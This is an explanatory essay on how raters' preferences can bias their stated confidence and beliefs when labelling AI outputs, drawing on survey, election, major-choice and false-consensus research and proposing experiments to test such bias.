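# Bias in raters' stated confidence and preferences when labelling AI outputs

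## What raters are asked, and how a preference can enter the answer

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to judge what the models write. These people are raters, also called annotators or labellers in many papers. Raters label outputs, score them or pick the better of two, and developers use the results to train and compare models and to judge whether they are safe. Some projects also ask a rater how confident she is, whether an output is factually right, or how other raters will vote. Her answers to these extra questions report what she believes, but they can be biased towards what she likes or wants. Pollsters see the same pattern in elections, where voters tend to expect their own candidate to win. It is harder to spot in raters, since a rater may like an answer because it is correct.

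Most tests for this kind of bias come from survey research, economics and psychology. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, gives a reason to expect them to carry over to labelling, which closely resembles a web survey because a person sees a stimulus and chooses from a fixed set of responses. In an experiment on hate speech, Beck and co-authors found that people labelled tweets differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. The experiment did not use AI outputs, and biases found in surveys may differ in size in labelling tasks.

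### One pair of answers, four questions

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether he can use ibuprofen for his sore back. Answer A says in two plain sentences that regular ibuprofen use can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys in people on this drug, so he should ask a pharmacist about an alternative. Answer B is longer and friendlier, with headings and bold type, and says the two drugs do not affect each other. A rater sees the answers side by side and gets four questions.

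| Question | Kind of report | Her answer | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | Own judgement | B | Nothing, unless the instructions tie "better" to an outside standard |
| How sure are you? | Stated confidence | 80% | Her record of being right, if her choices have a right answer |
| How likely is each answer to be correct? | Predicted correctness | A 70%, B 20% | An answer key |
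| What share of other raters would choose each? | Predicted consensus | A 35%, B 65% | A count of their votes |

She can, without contradiction, think A is far more likely to be right and still be quite sure that she likes B more. Her two correctness figures add up to 90% because she leaves some room for both answers being wrong. If the answers did not conflict, both could be right, and the figures could add up to more than 100%. Her confidence in choosing B has to equal her probability that B is correct only if "better" means "correct" and exactly one answer is correct. In that case, 80% and 20% would be inconsistent.

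Whether a rater is wrong to follow her preference depends on what "better" means. Her judgement is the label she gives when she applies the instructions, and her preference is the answer she likes or the conclusion she wants to win, whether or not it is correct. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, so their judgement and their preference were the same. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters had to put correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Under those instructions, the rater who picks B for its friendliness has made a mistake.

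Experts, too, give different verdicts depending on the question they are asked. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) had eye doctors compare case write-ups by an AI system with write-ups by the human author of each case, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's version in just 52.7% of pairs. The same doctors then scored both versions on five criteria, and the AI's scored higher on all five, sometimes by a wide margin. They found its proposed investigations appropriate 88.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the human's. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred the AI's version in only 36% of pairs, while residents preferred it in 67%. The consultants may have seen faults that the criteria didn't cover, or they may have liked a different kind of write-up, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

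### What each answer can be checked against

Predicted consensus is the easiest to check, since one only has to collect the other votes. In *Venire* (2024), a project on moderating online communities, crowd workers judged whether forum comments, rather than AI outputs, broke a rule. They then predicted whether agreement among six other workers would be high or low on each comment, earning ten cents for every correct prediction. They did not predict which verdict would win, so their answers could not show whether they expected the others to agree with them.

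Checking predicted correctness requires an answer key, a set of items whose correct labels are known independently of the raters. In medicine the key usually comes from other doctors. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had a panel of ten physicians mark AI answers as correct or not, and any two of them disagreed, on average, on about one answer in six. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 across the five AI models. A question about lisinopril and ibuprofen has a correct answer, but a study that uses such questions compares raters with a panel, which can be wrong or split.

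A rater's stated confidence can be checked only if the judgement itself can be. If she says she is 80% sure that B is the more accurate answer, an answer key can show whether she is right 80% of the time when she says this. If she is 80% sure that she likes B, the closest thing to a check is to ask her again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten participants, who came back after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that even a sincere preference is fixed and reported without error.

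Preferences have no truth outside the person who holds them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two large collections of ratings of AI outputs and found that raters disagreed about which response they preferred in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and about 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. Some of the raters who disagreed were surely careless, but others wanted different things from a response.

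Developers often combine several of these quantities in a single scale. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers used a nine-point scale to rate how confident they were that one summary was better than another. Meta's scale in *Llama 2* (2023) ran from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". A rater who is certain that the difference is trivial and a rater who has no idea which answer is better would both choose the last option. Anyone who later interprets that choice as a probability has to guess which the rater meant.

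### Where the answers go

Ratings enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper on the role of raters, describes four steps. Raters rank outputs by some criterion, and developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that scores any output, to those rankings. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. If enough raters choose answers like B, the reward model will give high scores to something those answers share, which may be warmth, bold type or unfounded reassurance. Some developers also weight each comparison by the rater's stated confidence.

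Filtering ratings by agreement catches raters who weren't paying attention, but it can't catch a preference that most raters share, because a shared preference also makes ratings agree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preference data, used this kind of filter. It started with three to five ratings per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the sample if those three were more than two points apart.

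Ratings also decide how models score in evaluations. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) run a public platform much like the running example, where clinicians type in a medical question, read two anonymous answers and choose one, a tie or neither. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had given 1,571 preferences, which the platform uses to rank models. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians could favour persuasive but incorrect answers too often, since nobody checks the answers against clinical truth. Other evaluations ask doctors for verdicts instead of preferences. In HealthBench, a test of AI health advice, physicians judge whether a response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looked at 29,511 of these cases and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

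Safety reviews often rely on far fewer people. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged the same 50 AI responses, and one found 52% appropriate while the other found 70%. One clinician may be stricter than the other, without any preference affecting the ratings. But a developer who had hired only one of them would have reported a rate 18 percentage points higher or lower than the other clinician's.

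### Calibration and preference-driven distortion

A rater is *calibrated* when her stated probabilities match the frequencies. Of all the answers to which she gives a 70% chance of being correct, 70% are correct, and likewise for every other figure she uses:

P(correct | stated probability = p) = p

A rater is overconfident if only half of the answers she gives with 70% confidence are correct. Only a set of confidence reports can be calibrated or miscalibrated, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

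In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 98 lay people read medical answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. They were right between 50% and 53% of the time, no better than chance. Yet their average confidence was close to 3.9 on a five-point scale, and it was about as high for wrong guesses as for right ones. The scale doesn't record probabilities, so strictly it can't be used to compute calibration, and the guesses were about who wrote an answer, not whether it was correct. Still, a developer could not use confidence like this to separate good labels from bad.

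*Preference-driven distortion* is a different fault. It is the part of a reported belief that the rater's preference causes and her evidence does not. To pin it down, hold fixed everything she has read and knows, and compare the probability she reports with the one she would report if she did not care which answer came out on top. Let r(E, L) be her report given evidence E and liking L, with L = 0 for a rater who has no preference. Then

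distortion = r(E, L) − r(E, 0)

If a rater gives B a 35% chance because she likes it, but would have given it 20% as a neutral reader, the distortion is 15 percentage points. Nobody sees both numbers, because she either likes B or does not. The missing number has to come from an experiment, from comparable raters or from a statistical assumption.

A rater can have either fault without the other. One who adds 15 points to her stated confidence in every answer, whether she likes it or not, is overconfident for reasons unrelated to her preferences. A rater can also be biased by her preferences and still be well calibrated overall. Suppose she gives each of 100 answers a 60% chance of being correct. She likes 50 of them, and the evidence supports only 50% for these, so liking them has added ten points. She dislikes the other 50, for which the evidence supports 70%, so disliking them has subtracted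 ten points. If the answers turn out as the evidence suggests, 25 of the liked answers and 35 of the disliked ones are correct, for a total of 60. Her calibration at 60% is perfect, even though every report is ten points off in the direction of her preference. To detect this bias, a researcher has to know which answers she liked and check the two groups separately.

### Five routes from liking to believing

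*Projection* is predicting that other people, or an AI system, will judge or choose as one does oneself. The rater picks B and, with no other evidence, expects 80% of the others to pick it too. Some projection is sensible, because her own reaction is one observation of how people react to B, and she should use it if she knows little about the other raters. The error is expecting more agreement than that observation justifies, and the size of this error has to be measured.

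*Wishful thinking* means believing an outcome is more likely because one wants it. Here the rater takes both drugs herself and would hate to give up ibuprofen, so she finds B's all-clear more probable. For this to happen, she must have a stake in the conclusion and not merely like how B reads. She probably has no such stake in most of the items she rates.

People also *justify a choice already made*. Psychologists explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding on to a choice while doubting it. After clicking B, the rater raises her estimate of B's chance of being correct from 20% to 40%, so that her choice looks reasonable. This effect depends on the order of the questions. In the ophthalmology study, the doctors stated a preference before scoring quality, so it could have influenced their scores. On average, though, their scores did not match their choices, so if they were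 adjusting the scores to justify their choices, they did not do it thoroughly. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked raters two questions about the same pair of answers on one page, which answer looked more human and which they would rather endorse, and told them to treat these as separate judgements. It is unclear whether people can do that on request.

A *halo* is a good overall impression that spills over into judgements of particular qualities. For example, B's headings and warm tone make its pharmacology look sounder. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) include a rule that headings, bullet lists and bold text should not influence the assessment. On MedArena, answers with more bold text won more often and answers with more lists won less often, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote them. This links style to the clinicians' choices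 but not yet to their beliefs, because nobody asked them how likely each answer was to be correct.

In the last route, *expressive responding*, a person gives an answer that signals her side while privately believing something else. The rater thinks health advice has become far too timid and enters 90% for B to register the complaint, though she would never bet on B at those odds. This seems unlikely to happen much on a question about ibuprofen, and more likely on political material. Beck reviews studies in which conservative and liberal annotators labelled political arguments and racist or toxic language differently, but those differences may have been sincere, and again most of the texts were written by people.

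### The innocent explanation

In all five routes, the rater's preference affects the belief she reports. Usually, though, the belief explains the preference. The rater reads both answers, concludes on the evidence that one is correct, and prefers it for that reason. Her preference and her stated probability will then match as closely as a very biased rater's would, even though her preference hasn't biased her answer. If she is mistaken about the drugs, she has made a factual error rather than fallen into wishful thinking.

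Clinicians on MedArena gave written reasons for 153 of their 1,571 preferences. About a fifth of the reasons concerned accuracy, for instance that one model had found the right diagnosis, and about a third concerned depth and detail. These reasons are weak evidence of whether accuracy drove the preferences, because fewer than one preference in ten came with a reason, and a person defending a choice made for style would also write that the answer was more accurate.

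A common cause can produce the same pattern too. Perhaps the rater's own doctor once told her that the two drugs are fine together, which makes B seem both truer and more agreeable. The correlation between what people want and what they say they expect is called the *preference–expectation link*, a neutral name that leaves the cause open. Even a strong link among raters does not establish that their preferences distort their stated beliefs. A stronger sign of distortion is that a rater's stated belief moves when something changes what she wants but leaves her evidence the same.

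### When a preference is an error

If the rater's liking for B shaped her answer, the job the developer gave her determines whether that is a fault. Coyne distinguishes three roles that RLHF projects tend to mix up.

Under *extension*, raters stand in for the designers and answer as the designers would if they had the time. Coyne's sample question is "Which best fits company policy?" Raters are meant to apply the company's taste rather than their own. If the company wants terse answers, a rater who favours B for its warmth is making an error, even though there is no fact about how warm a chatbot should be. Coyne's clearest case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out labellers who agreed with them too rarely.

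Under *evidence*, a rater's judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something they did not already know. It may concern a fact, as in "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Coyne places medication dosage in this class because the matter is objective and the designers know no more about it than the raters. Whether a rater likes B should not affect her answer. The evidence may also concern what a community thinks, as in "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A rater can help with that in two ways. As a member of a representative sample, she contributes her own honest reaction, which is what the developer wants to count. As a judge of what other people think, she has to weigh that reaction against whatever else she knows about them, and if she lets it override that knowledge, she is projecting her own view onto them.

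Under *authority*, raters as a group have some right to decide how the system behaves, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks no single annotator has this right. The group must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must have accepted its authority. Raters who answer "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" are making a decision, so their preferences belong in the answer, and correcting for those preferences would overrule their vote.

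The running example falls under more than one of these at once. B's claims about the drugs are a matter of evidence. Its tone is a matter of extension, where Coyne puts style because the company has to answer for how its product talks. The bare question "Which is better?" collects both in one click, and no one can later tell from that click which part the rater was answering. Coyne blames vague instructions for much of this. If labellers are told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one will follow company policy, another the facts and a third her own values. Coyne's remedy is to split the task into separate questions, each with its own choice of raters, wording and way of combining answers. Some projects already do part of this. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref records separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

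Some older projects show odd combinations under this scheme. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) ended its instructions by telling raters to decide "based on your own preference". But it had picked its 16 raters because their choices in a qualifying round agreed most with those of five student authors. By Coyne's reasoning, selecting raters who share the researchers' taste and then asking them to follow their own undercut each other.

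Coyne's argument is conceptual, and the paper calls for experiments on how much instructions change what raters do. It also separates fact from style more sharply than a patient might. The man with the sore back may read all of B but give up on A halfway through, and a correct warning will not protect his kidneys if he doesn't finish reading it. So style can matter even to a developer who cares only about his health. The developer can ask about style in a separate question and keep it out of the probability that B is correct.

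## Testing reported expectations for the influence of preferences

A developer who sees only that a rater clicked B can't tell whether she likes B or believes it. Economists have the same problem with choices of every kind, and since the early 1990s many of them have asked people directly for their beliefs, as probabilities. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) reviews how this practice developed. Economists used to infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. That works when people know what each option will bring. Otherwise, their choices also depend on what they expect, and many combinations of preferences and expectations lead to the same choice.

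Manski's example is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half. Experimenters took this as evidence of a taste for fairness, but a purely selfish proposer may also offer half. Suppose she has $10 and thinks that an offer of c dollars has a c/10 chance of being accepted. Her expected payoff is (10 − c) × c/10, which is highest at c = 5. If she instead thinks the chance is 1/2 + c/10, up to a maximum of 1, she does best to offer $2.50. Manski works through six types of proposer, with two possible aims (selfish or fair) and three possible beliefs about what the other player will accept. Four of the six offer half, and two of those four are selfish.

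Economists usually assumed that people's expectations were correct, so that they had only preferences to infer. Manski calls this "hopelessly optimistic", because ordinary people would have to solve forecasting problems on which economists disagree. Survey researchers now ask people for the percent chance that they will lose a job, be a victim of crime or die by some age. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) separates questions about the state of the world, such as the chance of living to 75, from questions about the person's own future choices, such as whether she will still work full-time after 62. A rater's predicted correctness is an expectation about the state of the world.

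The analysis so far treats the stated probability as an input to the choice. Manski's review mostly assumes that people report the probabilities they believe. If people instead adjust their reports to fit their choices, the analysis will be wrong. Suppose a student thinks she has a 70% chance of enjoying economics and a 70% chance of enjoying history, and picks economics to please her parents. Afterwards, to feel better about her choice, she reports 80% for economics and 60% for history. An economist who trusts these figures will conclude that she chose economics because she expected to enjoy it more. *Can Subjective Expectations Data Be Used in Choice Models?* (Zafar, 2010) points out that such reports lead economists to overestimate how much expected enjoyment influences choices.

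Smoking shows why it matters whether preferences influence reported expectations. *Subjective Expectations* (2009), a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, used US survey respondents' estimates of their own chances of survival. If we assume that smokers know the objective risks, their behaviour suggests that they care little about their health or their future. Their own estimates suggest that they care a good deal, but put too much weight on their genes and too little on their habits. The dissertation recommends personalised information campaigns to correct this mistake. But a smoker who enjoys cigarettes has a motive to play down the harm. If her belief results from her habit, it can't be the reason she smokes, and an information campaign may achieve little.

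### What a correlation leaves open

Let p be how much a rater likes an answer and b the probability she gives that it is correct. Each may affect the other:

b = αp + u

p = δb + v

Here α is the effect of preference on reported belief, the distortion a researcher is looking for. The coefficient δ is the effect of belief on preference, which could make the two correlate without any such distortion. The terms u and v contain everything else that affects belief and preference, and may have causes in common.

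Regressing b on p gives a slope of cov(b, p)/var(p). Assume that u and v vary equally. If preference has no effect on belief (α = 0), belief has its full effect on preference (δ = 1) and u and v are unrelated, then b = u and p = u + v, so the slope is 1/2. The slope is also 1/2 if u and v are unrelated, belief has no effect on preference and α = 1/2, or if neither affects the other but u and v have a correlation of 1/2. In each case, raters who like an answer ten points more give it, on average, a five-point higher chance of being correct. Economists call this an *identification problem* because the data fit several sets of causes, and adding raters would make the estimate of the slope more precise without distinguishing between them.

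Factors that affect both preferences and expectations are easy to find. Wiswall and Zafar, who studied how students choose majors, found that a student's taste for a subject is correlated with what she expects to earn from it. Analyses that ignore this correlation exaggerate how much money matters to her. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators made over 7,000 annotations, some of them after seeing a label suggested by a language model. The suggestions moved their labels towards the model's and raised their confidence. Someone who didn't know about the suggestions could have found a correlation between labels and confidence and concluded that one caused the other. The experiment measured labels, not preferences, but a suggestion could similarly affect both a rater's reported preference and her reported expectation.

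### Voters and the candidates they want

The simplest test, a cross-section, is to ask many people at one time what they want and what they expect, then compare the expectations of those who want different things. Delavande and Manski (2011), in *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, did this with the American Life Panel, an internet survey. In 2008 respondents gave the percent chance that Barack Obama, John McCain or someone else would win the presidency. As the measure of preference, they also gave the percent chance that they would vote for each of them if they voted. This measure seems to capture liking, because in 2010 respondents also rated candidates on a scale from cold to warm, and the difference between two candidates' ratings correlated at 0.86 with respondents' voting chances.

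| Respondent's own chance of voting for the Democrat | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance given to Obama winning, September 2008 | 40% | 43% | 51% | 61% | 65% |
| Average chance given to the Democrat winning, governors' races in 12 states, September 2010 | 32% | 37% | 48% | 59% | 63% |

Committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 points in their expectations for the same election. The pattern held for men and women, for white and non-white respondents, and at every level of schooling. In 2008, expectations rose about twice as steeply with preference among people with no more than 12 years of schooling as among those with 16 or more, though the difference was smaller in 2010. The panel overrepresented white and college-educated people relative to the electorate, but that can't explain a gap found within each group.

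Respondents' expectations did respond to news. Between mid-September and the end of October 2008, as the polls moved towards Obama, the median stated chance of an Obama win rose from 45% to 50% among people certain not to vote for him and from 60% to 80% among those certain to vote for him. The gap between the two groups doubled. *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future*, a later study of voters, reviews similar evidence that preferences strongly influence expectations while new information still moves them.

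Elections are a good place to test whether preferences distort expectations, because there are few innocent reasons for the two to be linked. A rater may like an answer because it is correct, but few people want a candidate to become president because he is ahead. A voter may reasonably treat her own vote as slight evidence of how others will vote, but it adds little to what the polls show. Preferences and expectations could still share a cause, since Obama's supporters may have watched different channels and talked to different neighbours, and so seen different evidence. Some respondents may also have overstated their candidate's chances to show support. Delavande and Manski had expected little systematic disagreement because polls were widely available, and they declined to guess what mental process produced the disagreement they found.

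They had interviewed the same people several times, in seven waves in 2008 and three in 2010, so they could also compare each respondent's change in preference from one wave to the next with her change in expectation. This removes the effect of anything about her that stays fixed, such as an optimistic temperament or a lifelong circle of Democratic friends. When a respondent's chance of voting Democratic rose by ten points, the chance she gave the Democrat of winning rose by about 2.6 points in 2008, and by 1.9 and 2.7 points in the two sets of 2010 races. The 2008 figure is close to the cross-sectional result, in which a 100-point difference in preference went with a 25-point difference in expectation, so fixed traits probably don't explain much of the gap. Events during the campaign still could. If Obama did well in a debate, a viewer might like him more and also reasonably think he was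 more likely to win. Respondents also reported both numbers in the same interview, so the data don't show which changed first.

### Students and the majors they choose

A panel is more informative when it surveys people before and after a decision, because a researcher can then check whether beliefs shift to fit the choice. Zafar surveyed 161 second-year students at Northwestern University while they were deciding on a major, and 117 of them again a year later, after the deadline for declaring one. The students gave the percent chance that, in a given major, they would graduate on time, get good grades, enjoy the coursework, have their parents' approval, find a job, enjoy the work and have time for family. They also estimated their weekly hours and their income at age 30.

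Students' expectations were linked to their preferences from the start. Students majoring in the natural sciences put their chance of enjoying the coursework at 79% on average, and everyone else put it at 52%. Zafar draws no conclusion from this, because students who expect to enjoy chemistry will tend to choose chemistry. He tests how beliefs changed over the year. If students were justifying their choices, their beliefs about the major they had kept should have improved compared with their beliefs about majors they had passed over.

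That mostly did not happen. Zafar compared the students' current major with their second-favourite and least favourite majors on ten outcomes, making 20 comparisons. Three were statistically significant at the 5% level, all for the least favourite major: hours of coursework, enjoyment of the work and salary at 30. Chance would produce one on average. It would produce three or more about 8% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because the same students answered every question. Students also came to expect less enjoyment from coursework in every category, including their own major, which someone defending her choice would be unlikely to do.

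The students may have chosen a major before the first survey and already adjusted their answers to fit. Just over half of the 117 had declared a major by then. Zafar repeated the test on the other 56 and again found three significant results out of 20, two of them the same as before. With only 56 students, a small shift could easily go unnoticed, so the study found no serious sign of dissonance but does not rule it out.

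Another of its results shows how hard it is to separate causes with a panel alone. Students lowered most of their expectations for a major they had dropped. Zafar takes this as evidence that they revise their beliefs sensibly, presumably because they had tried the subject and learned that it didn't suit them. But students who wanted to feel good about quitting would have given the same answers. The data fit both explanations because dropping a major wasn't randomly assigned.

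### How both findings can be true

Delavande and Manski report a large gap and Zafar reports no serious bias, but the findings are compatible. Both found that people who prefer an option expect better things of it. Only Zafar tested whether making a choice widens the gap. Suppose a student has long loved history and adds ten points to every hopeful figure she gives about it. If she does this in both surveys, her answers won't change, so Zafar's test would not detect the bias even though every hopeful figure is too high. His result is evidence against the idea that students justify their choices afterwards, but much weaker evidence against wishful thinking that was there from the start.

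The settings differ too. A student who deceives herself about chemistry has to study it, while a voter who deceives herself about an election loses nothing by it. Zafar's students were thinking hard about a decision they could still easily reverse, and Zafar expects more bias when a choice is hard to undo. Unlike voters, they also had no side to support. Each of these differences could make voters' expectations less reliable than students', though neither study tested any of them.

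Choices can move opinions in other conditions. In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, participants chose a political candidate on the basis of trivial characteristics, and the candidate then revealed an opinion that the researchers had assigned at random. Participants' median agreement with the right-wing view was 56 when their candidate held it and 39 when their candidate held the left-wing view. The effect was small. A random person from the first group would agree more with the right-wing view than a random person from the second about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The issue was also controversial, and a position on such an issue is probably easier to change than an estimate of weekly coursework.

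### Assigning the preference at random

Researchers can test whether preferences cause beliefs by assigning preferences to participants. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed people the price history of a financial asset and paid them for predicting its later price accurately. Some would also receive more money the higher the later price was, and others more the lower it was. Their predictions did not affect this extra payment. Those who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher prices than those who gained from low prices.

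The groups differed only in what they stood to gain, so evidence, knowledge and temperament were the same on average. In the earlier notation, where r(E, L) is the report a person gives on evidence E with liking L, the experiment estimates

average r(E, high) − average r(E, low)

This is the combined distortion of the two groups. Measuring how far each group was from a neutral forecast would require a third group with no stake in the outcome.

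The payments also gave participants a reason to hedge, which would have reduced or reversed the difference. Someone who earned more when the price was high could predict a low price, so that she would collect the accuracy bonus if her award was small. The bias was smaller for charts that left people less uncertain, and it didn't depend on how much Mayraz paid for accuracy. If participants had known the right answer and simply given the one they preferred, higher payments should have made them more careful.

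Not every stake has this effect. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants identified patterns on a screen. Participants were less likely to correctly identify patterns that meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. The effect was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous. It disappeared when the stake was a monetary gain, which Engelmann and colleagues take as a sign that negative emotions are an important cause. Mayraz did find a bias with monetary awards, but forecasting a price and recognising a pattern are different tasks, so it is hard to say why the results differ. If fear matters most, a rater who takes lisinopril and ibuprofen herself is at more risk of wishful thinking than one whose small bonus depends on the answer.

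Researchers can test the opposite direction by giving people information instead. Wiswall and Zafar gave college students true figures on what people earn, then asked again what the students expected to earn themselves. The students raised their expectations after good news and lowered them after bad news, but good news moved them more. A researcher can then estimate δ by checking whether the students' intended majors follow their new beliefs.

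Randomly assigning people a preference shows that preferences can change beliefs, but not how much of an existing correlation between the two is due to this effect. This is because a cash award in a laboratory may affect beliefs more or less than loyalty to a political party or a liking for friendly prose does.

### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

A person may report a belief that she would not act on, and a natural way to check is to compare her statement with a bet. Liu and Palmer (2021), in *Are Stated Expectations Actual Beliefs?*, used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people how much house prices in their area rose over the past year and how much they will rise over the next. Respondents then divided $1,000 between a savings account that paid 2% and a fund that followed local house prices, with a chance of receiving the proceeds.

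In Liu and Palmer's housing experiment, people's investments reflected their memories of past price growth as well as their stated forecasts. If the forecasts were the beliefs people act on, those memories should have had no further influence after accounting for the forecast, its uncertainty and the person's attitude to risk. In the 2015 round, with 2,963 respondents, each extra percentage point of forecast growth was associated with investing 0.93 percentage points more of the money in housing, and each extra point of remembered growth with another 0.54. That estimate adjusts only for demographics, but Liu and Palmer report that the result survives adjustments for risk and for errors in the forecasts. When they repeated the experiment in 2020–21 and asked respondents which they relied on more, 44% said past growth rather than their own forecast. Liu and Palmer suggest that people trust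 their forecasts less when they have to use them. Someone who forecasts 11% but remembers 5% growth last year might invest as though she expected 7%.

None of this requires wishful thinking, so a gap between what people say and how they bet is not in itself evidence that their preferences had any influence. The bet may also reflect their beliefs less accurately than what they say. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) summarises earlier research as giving strong evidence that people bet more on events they want to happen, but only weak and disputed evidence that they think those events more likely. A football fan, for example, may bet $20 on her own team just to make the match more exciting.

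People seem to be better at forecasting their own behaviour. Delavande and Manski report that people's stated chances of voting for a candidate predicted their votes well. A rater may therefore predict which answer she will choose more reliably than which answer is correct, though we can't infer this from elections alone.

### Running these tests on raters of AI outputs

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), the closest published work on AI outputs, is a cross-sectional study in which annotators checked labels suggested by an AI system. Those who reported liking AI more in a survey left more of its errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall. This would be expected if liking AI made people believe it, but it could also happen if people who had seen AI do well elsewhere both liked it more and checked it less. Over half of the annotators skipped the survey, and the study measured their corrections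 rather than their beliefs. No published study appears to have applied the stronger tests to raters of AI outputs, so the designs below are proposals.

A cross-sectional test using items with known answers would ask raters how much they like each answer and, in a separate question, how likely it is to be correct. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* separated two such questions by asking Americans before the 2024 election who they thought would win, "if you consider it rationally now", and then who they would choose if it were up to them. A labelling project can have thousands of items with known answers, whereas an election has only one result, so researchers could compare liked and disliked answers that got the same stated probability, as in the earlier calibration example. If the liked ones are correct less often, the raters'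 estimates are biased towards answers they like. The raters might still be making an honest mistake, for instance if they think that long answers are more reliable when they are actually less so.

A panel study could test whether choosing an answer changes raters' beliefs about it. All raters would read the ibuprofen answers and give their probabilities. A randomly selected half would then choose the better answer while the other half did something unrelated, and everyone would give probabilities again. If choosers raise their probability for the answer they picked by more than non-choosers raise theirs for the answer they initially rated higher, choosing has changed their beliefs. Randomising who chooses deals with the problem of Zafar's dropped majors. Waiting a few days before the second round would make raters less likely to repeat the numbers they remember. Like Zafar's study, this design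 would miss any distortion present before the choice.

All raters would be paid for accurate probabilities. A random third would also get a bonus if B turned out to be correct, another third would get one if A did, and the rest would get no bonus. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a five-point difference between two groups with 80% power takes about 390 raters per group, with each rater judging one pair. Since most raters have no stake in whether ibuprofen is safe, a second version of the experiment would change how likeable the answer is. One group would read B as written, and another would read the same claims in plain, terse prose. If raters give the friendlier original a higher probability of being correct, style has affected their beliefs, since the claims are the same. It would remain unclear whether they believed it because they liked it or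 because they took good formatting as a sign of competence. Neither version should be run on labels that a developer plans to train on, because the experiment is designed to bias them.

Another test would compare a rater's stated probabilities with her bets. After stating a probability that B is correct, she would choose between $1 if B is correct and $1 with a known chance of 10%, then 20%, and so on. If she says that B has a 20% chance but prefers the bet on B to a 35% lottery, her choice is inconsistent with her statement. The test is whether this inconsistency differs for answers she likes. If it is the same for all answers, the cause is probably something like the caution that Liu and Palmer describe. If she states high probabilities for her favourites but won't bet at those odds, she was probably expressing approval. If she bets more on her favourites than her stated probabilities justify,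 she may believe in them more than she admits, or she may just enjoy backing them. This design can't distinguish between those two explanations.

The random stake should be run first, because it is the only test that varies what the rater wants without changing what she knows. A pilot with language models as raters would be cheaper, but it could find no bias in a task where human raters would show plenty. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) put models through four studies in which people had reasoned towards conclusions they wanted, and the models did not reproduce the human results, even when told to answer as people with particular demographic traits.

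## Measuring how far raters project their own view onto other people and AI systems

The rater who chose answer B about ibuprofen expected 65% of the other raters to choose it too. Her own choice may have raised that forecast. Psychologists have measured this kind of projection since the 1930s, and economists have recently measured it in people predicting an AI system's choices. Some studies ask annotators to forecast each other's labels, but the experiments that established how to measure projection used students and online survey participants, who weren't labelling AI outputs.

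### The false consensus experiments

In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 320 Stanford undergraduates to imagine themselves in one of four situations. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there, then reveals that a crew has filmed your answer and asks you to sign a release letting the chain use it in a television commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said whether they would sign themselves. Those who would sign expected 76% of their peers to sign, while those who would refuse expected 57% to sign. Across the four situations, the two groups' estimates differed by an average of 17 points.

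This difference between people who hold a view and people who reject it is called the *false consensus effect*. Neither group has to believe that it is in the majority. The students who refused to sign still expected most of their peers to sign, just not as many as the signers expected.

Real decisions gave similar results. Ross and colleagues asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed thought that 62% of participants would agree, and the 32 who refused thought that 33% would. The actual figure was 60%, so the students who agreed were almost exactly right, while those who refused guessed far too low. Another 104 students who only read about the request gave nearly the same estimates, 61% and 30%.

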